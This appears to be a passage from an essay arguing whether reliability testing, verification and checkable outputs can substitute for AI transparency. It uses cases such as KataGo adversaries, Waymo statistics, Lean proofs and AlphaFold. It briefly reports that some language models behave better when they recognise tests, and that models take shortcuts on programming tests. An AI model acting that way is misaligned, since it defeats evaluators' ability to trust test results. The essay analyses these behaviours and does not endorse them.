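| An aircraft system fails catastrophically less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

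The third rate is roughly that of American drivers, and the fourth is what regulators expect of airliners, according to Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They add that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50 percent.

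The rule also holds only if the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system, testers recognise every failure, nobody chooses inputs to make the system fail, and the system stays the same after the tests.

In practice, these assumptions often fail. A hospital may buy a new scanner that produces slightly different images. A fraudster may try thousands of variations on a payment until one gets through. A developer may retain the same model name but retrain the model every month, and strictly speaking each new version has no track record. Some language models can also distinguish tests from real use, and if a model behaves better in tests, running more of the same tests will not reveal the difference.

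### Models with equal scores that behave differently

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how models behave when conditions change. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models belong to the same Rashomon set but may behave very differently on other data, and the developer can't use the test score to choose between them.

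In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same images, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They then tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, on heavily degraded versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
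|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy fell sharply on all the unusual images, as it would for almost any classifier of that time. The differences between the copies were more surprising. A copy one standard deviation above the average and another one standard deviation below it would differ by 0.2 points on ordinary photographs but by nearly 5 on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on degraded ones.

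A larger classifier, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, was more accurate on every test. But its copies' accuracy still varied by 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, and by only 0.1 on ordinary ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They compared ten versions that differed only in their random starting point for the last stage of training. The versions' performance varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The test with the unfamiliar camera had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

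Underspecification makes it risky to assume that a new version of a model will be reliable because the previous one was. A developer who retrains a model with the same data and method may get the same test score but different behaviour with the new camera. Underspecification also differs from the fault in the pneumonia model, where the data favoured the wrong pattern, so any accurate model would have learned it. Here both good and bad models fit the data, so choosing a better one need not reduce accuracy.

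D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check specific behaviour the application requires, such as equal accuracy with every type of camera. These tests need no access to the model's internals, so these results support broader testing more directly than they support transparency. But testers have to think of a possible problem, such as a change of camera, before they can test for it. Readable models need such tests too. The additive models described earlier usually lost less accuracy than boosted trees on unfamiliar data, but they sometimes failed far worse.

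### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture each other's groups of stones by surrounding them. The Go program KataGo chooses its moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

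1. The adversary plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. Before each move, it uses KataGo's own network to predict how KataGo will reply. It can run the network on any position but cannot see the weights.
3. It learns only from its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Whenever it wins often enough, the researchers give it a stronger version of KataGo to play.

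The first adversary got KataGo, which was playing without search, to end the game too early. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained another adversary, which exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until just one move before.

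The adversary won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet amateurs beat the adversary easily. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, sometimes after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

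Ordinary games provide little evidence about such positions, because sensible opponents hardly ever create them. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate when inputs arrive at random, but an opponent who has found one such position can steer towards it in every game.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the improved program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

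- *More training on known attacks.* A new adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. Another adversary used rings to win 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* After nine rounds, the defended program beat nearly all the earlier adversaries. A new one still won 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting, after training with less than 5 percent of the computation that had gone into the program.
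- *A different kind of network.* The researchers replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, and it lost to ring attacks too.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But no later defence appears to have held against an adversary trained to break it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of guarantees against such attacks, describes the same cycle elsewhere in machine learning. A defence stops one method of attack, and attackers find another that it doesn't cover.

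Go is a hard case for premise 3 because a Go program is about as self-contained as a system can be. The rules never change, the opponent can only place a stone or pass, and anyone can see who won. KataGo was also far better than people at Go, yet it failed in a way that a beginner could learn to avoid. Neither high performance nor a closed setting is therefore enough to make a system robust.

The case supports transparency less than one might expect, because Wang and colleagues found the weakness by searching from outside. They examined the network's internals only afterwards, and found a few channels in one layer that responded differently when a ring was present. This finding may eventually help someone repair the program.

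### Driverless cars

The reliability of self-driving cars is easier to judge from the outside. Crashes are easy to recognise, few people try to cause them, and the cars can be compared with human drivers. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, also publishes how many miles its cars travel with nobody in the driver's seat.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) has the newest peer-reviewed figures. It compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates, based on police records, in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that set off airbags or caused injuries or suspected serious injuries. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less frequent, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

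Kusano and colleagues work at Waymo, but a study by an outside organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that American regulators require and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) breaks the results down by city, with reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, and a 4 percent increase in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little.

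By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. According to Waymo, the cars had 95 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58.

Deaths are much rarer, so the evidence about them is weaker. Even if the cars had driven those 271.3 million miles without a death, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their fatal crash rate at about 11 per billion miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatalities. Showing that the cars were ten times as safe as people by this measure would take about 3 billion miles without a death. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the public will demand cars 100 or even 1,000 times as safe.

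The evidence also applies only to conditions like those in the data. The comparisons leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that the results may not hold in new places or for other companies, most of which do not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage, so it can include every company that files reports. However, this method cannot show how often the cars crash.

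The assumption that the system stays the same does not hold either, because Waymo combines the miles driven by many versions of its software. Waymo argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing them by version would leave too little data for each. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating the service's overall effect on safety, but a new version could still have a new fault. Waymo decides whether to release each version on other grounds, including tests of its driving behaviour and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It can use the miles to check that decision afterwards, but they could not have justified the first driverless trips because no driverless miles had been recorded yet.

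### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification can cover every input in a range instead of a sample. A well-known example with neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five instructions: no turn needed, weak left, strong left, weak right or strong right. An early version looked up its answers in a table of about two gigabytes. To save memory, engineers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds.

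In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a program called Reluplex and used it to check these networks. One requirement was that a network must never output "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for 42 of the 45 networks. The proof covers every combination of the five input numbers within stated limits, such as a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. Reluplex also found an input for which one network violated a different requirement, and some other checks ran out of time.

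The method relies on the simple form of the neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

output = 2 × max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1)

Suppose the output must never exceed 3 when *x* is between 0 and 2. In that range the first neuron always passes its number on. The second gives zero until *x* reaches 1, so up to that point the output is 2*x*, which is at most 2. Above 1, the output is 2*x* − (*x* − 1) = *x* + 1, which is at most 3. Two short calculations therefore cover infinitely many inputs. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but a verifier can rule out huge numbers of them at once.

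Such a proof guarantees that the network never gives the forbidden answer in that range, but doesn't explain why. Reluplex does look inside the network, because it uses all the weights, but nobody has to understand how the network reaches its answers. The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses the inputs within the range, which no number of clean trials can ensure. If engineers retrain the network, they can run the check again.

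The question is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network. Later verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but they mostly prove a narrower claim, that no tiny change to one particular image will alter its label. Verification also requires someone to write the requirement in terms of the inputs, which is an obstacle for many tasks. "Close, straight ahead and approaching" translates directly into limits on distance and angle, but nobody can define a pedestrian by setting limits on pixels, or a harmful answer by setting them on tokens.

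A proof about the network also doesn't guarantee that the aircraft is safe. If a faulty sensor reports a nearby aircraft as distant, the network may produce the correct output for that input, which is not to turn, and the two aircraft may collide.

### What should count as a reason for trust

Engineers combine these kinds of evidence in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links tests, proofs and analysis to a claim about safety. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that airliners meet their target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours because engineers examine the design as well as test it. Tests add enough evidence only after this examination has given engineers good reason to think the design contains few or no faults.

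To see how much the examination contributes, suppose it leaves engineers 95 percent confident that a system has no faults, and the system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. If *q* is the chance that a faulty system would get through 1,000 hours, the chance of another 10,000 clean hours is

(0.95 + 0.05*q*¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05*q*).

With the examination, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is never below about 96 percent, whatever *q* is. Without it, the engineers could expect only a 50 percent chance. Nearly all of the 96 percent comes from the examination, so that figure is only as reliable as the engineers' judgement of the design.

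Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of understanding infeasible for machine learning at present, and they call proposals for AI with guaranteed safety speculative. They recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can examine fully. A guard might stop a robot arm whenever it approaches the edge of its permitted area, regardless of the model's commands. But a guard for a car needs the positions of other vehicles, and detecting them usually takes machine learning as well. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several different perception systems, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

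Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, holds that careful validation and experiments matter far more than a detailed account of how a system works. Whoever deploys a system has decided that it is fit for some purpose, Kroll argues, so others can demand the reasons for that decision and check them. An operator who has no good reasons has been negligent, however complicated the system is. Kroll points to aviation as a field in which complex systems still come with strong guarantees.

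Aviation fits this view poorly, because according to Bloomfield and Rushby those guarantees depend on a nearly complete understanding of the design. Kroll's other examples raise a similar problem. One is a lending model that judges applicants by the quality of their clothes, which Kroll says a critical evaluation should reject. Evaluators will see this at once if clothing is a named input, but if the model works from photographs, they must either suspect clothing and test for it or find out what the model uses.

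How much this disagreement matters depends on the acceptable failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, as a rough guide, that weak assurance corresponds to one failure in a thousand, modest assurance to one in a million, strong assurance to one in a billion, and assurance against risks to humanity's existence to one in a trillion. A post office could show that its address reader meets the one-in-a-thousand level by testing it on 3,000 randomly chosen envelopes without an error, and a wrong reading only delays a letter. For that system, Kroll's approach is enough and premise 3 works well. Showing a rate of one in a trillion would take about three trillion trials without a failure, and a single failed trial could be the catastrophe.

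## Self-contained systems and outputs that can be checked

Premise 3 concerns systems that are self-contained as well as robust. As KataGo's defeats showed, a closed setting does not make a system reliable, but it can let people catch mistakes without looking inside the system. How well this works depends on four conditions, which can hold separately:

1. *A fixed task.* The system does one job, and the job stays the same after testing.
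2. *Known inputs.* Developers can describe in advance everything the system might receive.
3. *Checkable outputs.* Someone can tell whether an output is right without knowing how the system produced it, and can do so before anyone relies on it.
4. *Few outside effects.* A wrong output does little harm, and the system does not change the conditions it works in.

The table grades five kinds of system. One is an AI model that writes proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

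| System | Fixed task | Known inputs | Checkable outputs | Few outside effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | yes | yes | the result of a game, but few single moves | yes |
| AI prover with Lean | yes, once someone has stated the theorem | yes | yes | mostly |
| Protein-structure predictor | yes | mostly | yes, but slowly | depends on the use |
| Credit model | yes | until the economy changes | only for loans granted, and late | no |
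| General-purpose agent | no | no | sometimes | no |

Even a chess program's outputs are only partly checkable. Anyone can see who won, and for positions with up to seven pieces, tables give the result of perfect play. In most other positions, the best evidence that a move is good is another strong program's evaluation. This matters little, because the worst a bad move can do is lose a game.

A credit model also turns one form into one score, but the lender can check only some of its outputs. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those borrowers default. The lender learns, perhaps years later, that 5 percent of its approvals were mistakes, but it doesn't learn how many of the 400 people it refused would have repaid. A refusal can also push someone towards more expensive borrowing, which makes a later default more likely.

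A general-purpose agent meets almost none of these conditions. Each user gives it a new task, its inputs can include any web page or email (some written to mislead it), and it may delete a file before anyone checks the decision.

Checkable outputs can make up for a system's weaknesses. If a check catches every wrong output before anyone uses it, a strange input or a hidden fault only wastes an attempt.

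### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Facebook has to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if a black box proposes a group, a computer can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs of users.

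This check works only when the black box outputs a group. If it outputs that no such group exists, nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm that. Safety claims tend to have the same problem, because they are claims that no input will make a system do something terrible.

A mathematical proof can make a claim of this kind checkable, because each step either follows from earlier ones or does not. Proofs are therefore the best example for the argument that people don't need transparency. AI systems produced a great many proofs in 2026.

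### What Lean checks

To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first writes a definition (a number is even if it equals 2 × *k* for some whole number *k*) and then the statement to be proved. The proof must give a whole number that, when doubled, equals the sum. If the two numbers are 2*j* and 2*k*, their sum is 2 × (*j* + *k*), so that number is *j* + *k*. Lean's core program, called the kernel, accepts each step only if it follows, by one of a fixed set of rules, from the definitions, the axioms or something already proved. If a step is missing, the kernel rejects the proof.

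Two results from the autumn of 2026 show how far AI systems have taken this. One concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether *n* yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. In October, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation with a Lean proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time grows roughly as

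2^(*C* × *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*))

for some constant *C*. What matters is that the multiplier of *n* shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*. It shrinks very slowly. Leaving out *C* and taking logarithms to base 2, the multiplier is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶, a half when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, and a sixteenth when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

The other result, VP ≠ VNP, followed in November. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables the determinant is still quick to compute, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent is not. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's proof shows that any method of computing the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table with additions and multiplications needs at least about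 2^(*C* × (log *n*)^(4/3)) operations. A polynomial such as *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* × log *n*). Since (log *n*)^(4/3) is log *n* times a factor that keeps growing, the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial. Like the answer that there is no group of 300 friends, this theorem is a claim that something doesn't exist, but a computer can check its proof.

People can trust these proofs without understanding the models that found them. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refuted ETH, and it reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input while writing 14 million tokens. A person would need about 700 hours to read that much text. The model may have reasoned badly along the way or succeeded by luck, but the kernel checks only the finished proof. In the first section's terms, *s* is close to zero, because a faulty proof fails the check and the model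 can try again.

Verifying the collision-avoidance networks was much harder because those proofs had to be about the networks themselves. Here the network outputs the proof, so it can be as large and opaque as its developer likes.

### What people still have to read

Lean establishes that a statement follows from certain definitions and axioms, but not that the statement means what people think it means. For example, a formal statement that 3-SAT has a fast algorithm requires definitions of "algorithm" and "running time". If those definitions allowed a ready-made table of answers for each *n* and counted only the lookup time, 3-SAT would trivially have a fast algorithm. Lean would accept a proof of this, but the proof would have no bearing on ETH. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, regards this kind of mismatch as the real issue with Lean-checked proofs,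 although he also expects people to find some bugs in Lean itself.

Reading a statement takes far less work than reading a proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation of ten results that OpenAI released in August meant reading twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien checked the statement for the refutation of ETH within a day of the announcement. He found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a bound slightly weaker than the one in the printed paper but still enough to refute ETH.

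A formal proof's axioms also need to be read. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* offers a Lean proof that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. The package has no gaps, but it assumes two axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. In December 2026, however, Fortnow still called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics. Lean checks only the steps from the axioms to the conclusion, so a sceptic should start with the two axioms and the definitions.

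The person who reads the statement must also be independent of the prover, because a model that writes both the statement and the proof could make the proof easier by changing the statement. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's disclosure that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. An error in that comparison could leave readers studying a printed argument that differs from the one Lean accepted, though it would not affect the theorem.

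### What checking left undone

Nobody will ever run the new algorithm for 3-SAT to save time. Szeider calculated that even the better of the paper's two versions just tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many to fit in any computer. The refutation is valuable for what people can learn from it about computation, but Lean's verification shows only that ETH is false.

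Researchers therefore kept working after the check. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. They gave up the best bound to get an argument that people could follow, which is the same trade-off as in premise 1. Fortnow, who assumed the result was right but had not verified it himself, recommended starting with O'Donnell's version. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof.

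OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, had a similar reception. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Podcast about the Topic*, Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with several other experts and with GPT-6 Astra, then explained it in two whiteboard talks. One of the experts was Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture.

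In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow describes checking a proof without understanding it. As a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours going through a manuscript until he felt he had checked every step, roughly as the proof checker Lean does. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, when he helped write a different proof.

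Intuition also helps people judge where else a method might work. Fortnow concluded from the argument for VP ≠ VNP that it offers no technique for settling P versus NP, which checking the proof in Lean could not have shown.

### The rules for STOC 2027

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, turned this concern into policy. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it. The organisers worried about the number and quality of papers, and about speakers who could not answer basic questions. The previous two conferences had each received about 800 submissions. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

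The new rules limit each author to five submissions and make the papers and authors' names public. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the main ideas and difficulties. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author must appear in person, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

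A video is limited evidence of understanding. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, and a well-rehearsed speaker can seem to understand more than they do. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a group of theorists who want hiring committees to test candidates' understanding of their own papers more thoroughly, for example in a blackboard talk.

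None of these rules requires anyone to examine a model. O'Donnell did not need OpenAI's weights to simplify its proof, and a STOC author can explain a theorem without knowing how the AI found it. People are demanding that the proof be transparent, but the model that produced it can remain a black box. A mathematician might still want to look inside the model to see how it arrived at an idea and learn to find similar ones, but the truth of the theorem doesn't depend on this.

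The episode also shows why the table's entry for AI provers under outside effects is only "mostly". Each proof can be checked on its own, but a system that produces many of them changes how conferences choose papers and universities choose staff. Even a correct proof can undermine other work. Researchers had derived many results from ETH, and those results, though not necessarily false, have now lost their support.

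### AlphaFold, where the check is slow

Most scientific predictions have no equivalent of Lean. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind contest in 2020, the organisers gave teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories had determined but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other entry. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists use AlphaFold every day, although nobody can follow how the network gets from a sequence to a shape.

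Researchers can check a prediction by determining the protein's structure in a laboratory, but this may take months or years, and if they did it for every protein they would not need AlphaFold. In practice they rely on a confidence score from 0 to 100 that AlphaFold gives each amino acid. The score estimates what percentage of the distances between nearby atoms would match an experiment, averaged over four tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). If 60 percent of the distances matched to within 0.5 ångströms, 80 percent to within 1, 95 percent to within 2 and all of them to within 4, the true score would be about 84.

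DeepMind treats scores above 90 as very high and scores below 50 as very low. Low scores often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. In DeepMind's first published set of predictions, 58 percent of the amino acids in human proteins scored above 70 and 36 percent scored above 90.

The score serves as a stand-in for understanding, but it is a weaker safeguard than Lean because the network that predicts the shape also predicts the score. Researchers have found several ways in which it can mislead:

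- *Errors despite high confidence.* In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with experimental data. Even in the most confident parts, errors were about twice as large as in structures determined by experiment, and about 10 percent of those parts had serious errors.
- *Proteins with two shapes.* Devlina Chakravarty and Lauren Porter tested AlphaFold 2 in 2022 on 98 proteins that switch between two stable shapes. In 94 percent of its predictions it found one shape and missed the other. Its confidence was still moderate to high for 74 percent of the amino acids that change position.
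- *Mutations.* Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters found in 2022 that AlphaFold 2 could predict a normal shape for a protein with a mutation known to stop it folding properly.
- *Drug binding.* AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts where small molecules attach to a protein. In 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues replaced the amino acids in a binding site with ones that could not hold the molecule, or that filled the space it needed. The model often placed the molecule there anyway.

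For the proteins that switch shape, the score may be accurate by its own definition. It predicts agreement with a single experimental structure, not whether the protein has another shape, so matching one of the two shapes is enough. In the binding experiment, by contrast, the researchers learned about the model itself. They changed its inputs, without examining the network's internal workings, and found that it was probably reproducing familiar arrangements instead of calculating the forces between atoms.

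### How a system stops being self-contained

The same version of AlphaFold can be self-contained for one user and not for another. A biologist who uses it to decide which of ten experiments to run first may lose a few weeks if the prediction is wrong, but the experiment will reveal the mistake. A company that uses the prediction in place of the experiment has removed that check. A clinic that uses AlphaFold to judge whether a patient's mutation is harmless has also given it a different task, one at which it is known to fail.

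A chess program's role can change in the same way. To detect cheating, websites compare players' moves with the moves a program rates highest. The program still receives positions and returns moves, but its output can now help end a player's career, and nobody can tell from the game alone whether the accusation is right. A credit model's role may instead stay the same while a recession changes the pool of applicants.

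In each case the model's weights can stay unchanged, so repeating the original tests would reveal nothing. Anyone who relies on a system being self-contained has to keep monitoring how people use it, which is a different job from examining the model and may fall to someone who did not build it.

Even when all four conditions hold, a checker tests only what someone has specified. In *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, Vidmar (2026) reports that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in the Lean-checked proofs from August. The proofs are correct, but Lean does not check attribution. Models that take shortcuts on programming tests similarly exploit what the tests leave unchecked.

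A more capable model is better at finding outputs that pass a check, including ones its users would not want, so the specification has to improve along with the model. Mathematicians can often specify what they want precisely enough because the statement of a theorem is short and experts agree on what its terms mean. A lender can specify that a borrower should repay, but would find it much harder to specify what makes a refusal fair.

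## Reasons for transparency other than debugging

Premise 2 is false if people often need transparency for reasons unrelated to faults. We can test the premise by imagining that developers have repaired every fault in a model, then asking what the people affected by the model could still lack.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, posed a thought experiment suggesting that people who use a reliable system without understanding it would lack very little. As Woods (2022) paraphrases it in *Machine Learning Interpretability*, a patient who needs an operation must choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90 percent cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80 percent cure rate. Choosing the human means 100 fewer cures per 1,000 patients. If a cure is all that matters, the patient should choose the AI.

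Now suppose that the patient is a singer with throat cancer, and that the AI damages the voice in 30 percent of operations and the human in 5 percent. The singer might reasonably choose the human, and needs only these two rates to decide. A hospital can collect them without examining the AI. The choice is harder if the AI decides during the operation how much tissue to remove, because the singer does not know how much weight it gives to preserving the voice and how much to the chance of a cure.

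The 90 percent could also be an average over very different patients. Suppose the AI cures 95 percent of people with ordinary anatomy but only 45 percent of the one in ten whose anatomy is unusual. The average is still 90 percent, but someone with unusual anatomy should choose the human, who cures 80 percent of both groups. Separate figures for each group would reveal the difference, but someone has to think to calculate them. If ten yes-or-no characteristics might matter, 100,000 operations provide an average of about 98 patients for each combination, which is usually enough to notice a large difference. With twenty characteristics, there are about ten combinations for every patient. Knowing which characteristics the AI responds to would then help.

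Finally, suppose that the AI injures the patient, who wants compensation. Some operations fail even when nobody has made a mistake, so a patient who has to prove negligence must show that this failure was avoidable. A recording might show that the AI cut an artery but not whether a more careful developer would have prevented it. Lawmakers can remove the need to prove negligence by making the hospital or manufacturer pay regardless of fault. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability makes claims easier to prove but still requires some evidence of a defect. A court may presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

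### The case that reliability is enough

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine already relies on treatments that nobody understands. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes two of his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. London also argued that plausible explanations can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible because their theory of cancer implied that this would prevent recurrence. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concluded that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" without evidence that their benefits make up for their errors.

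London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia model that gave asthmatics a low risk of death, which is to restrict each system to the decisions researchers have tested it for. A trial of the admission policy would probably have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after asthmatic patients had died, a risk that reading the model avoided.

The comparison with aspirin has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin's mechanism stays the same, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. An algorithm can also become inaccurate when the world changes. In their example, an algorithm learns that cancers are more often severe in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may go on overestimating the danger there, and patients may have unnecessary surgery.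 Regular testing could deal with this, although Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

Their other point, which does not depend on reliability, is that how an algorithm works depends on people's choices, while how aspirin works is a fact of nature. Someone chose what the algorithm should predict and from which data, so a patient can reasonably ask for a justification that nobody has to give for aspirin's mechanism.

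Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply to London on London's own terms. Doctors may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and a system can't help patients if doctors ignore it. Suppose doctors alone are right 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that a black box is right 90 percent of the time but doctors follow it for only 40 percent of patients, while an interpretable system is right 87 percent of the time and doctors follow it for 80 percent. Overall accuracy is then 84 percent with the black box and 85.6 percent with the interpretable system. This is a good reason to measure how doctors use a system, but the interpretable system's advantage would disappear if doctors came to trust black boxes that had proved reliable.

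Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the reliability argument a philosophical basis called *computational reliabilism*. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a system's output if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does, without the doctor having to follow the computation: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether results depend on quirks of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

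Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot replace such evidence. If a second program explains the first, the doctor needs some reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanations, but a much weaker one to a model that a person can read directly, such as the 56 graphs for pneumonia, because it doesn't need a second program to explain it.

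They do not claim that a justified belief is enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and are trying to be safe, so the system's reliability cannot settle the disagreement.

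Véliz and colleagues reply that facts and values are hard to separate inside a black box. If such a system recommends chemotherapy, the patient cannot tell whether the recommendation assumes that a longer life is worth more pain. Durán and Jongsma propose that the system rank several suitable treatments and give information about their risks and side effects. This would help the singer a great deal, but a ranking needs a standard for what is best, and the developer would still have to disclose it.

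The materials scientist Elizabeth Holm argued in *Science* in 2019 that black boxes are acceptable when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, or when they give the best results. The first condition depends on whose losses are counted, because a lender that wrongly refuses a customer loses a little interest, while the customer may lose a house.

### Whether people apply a double standard

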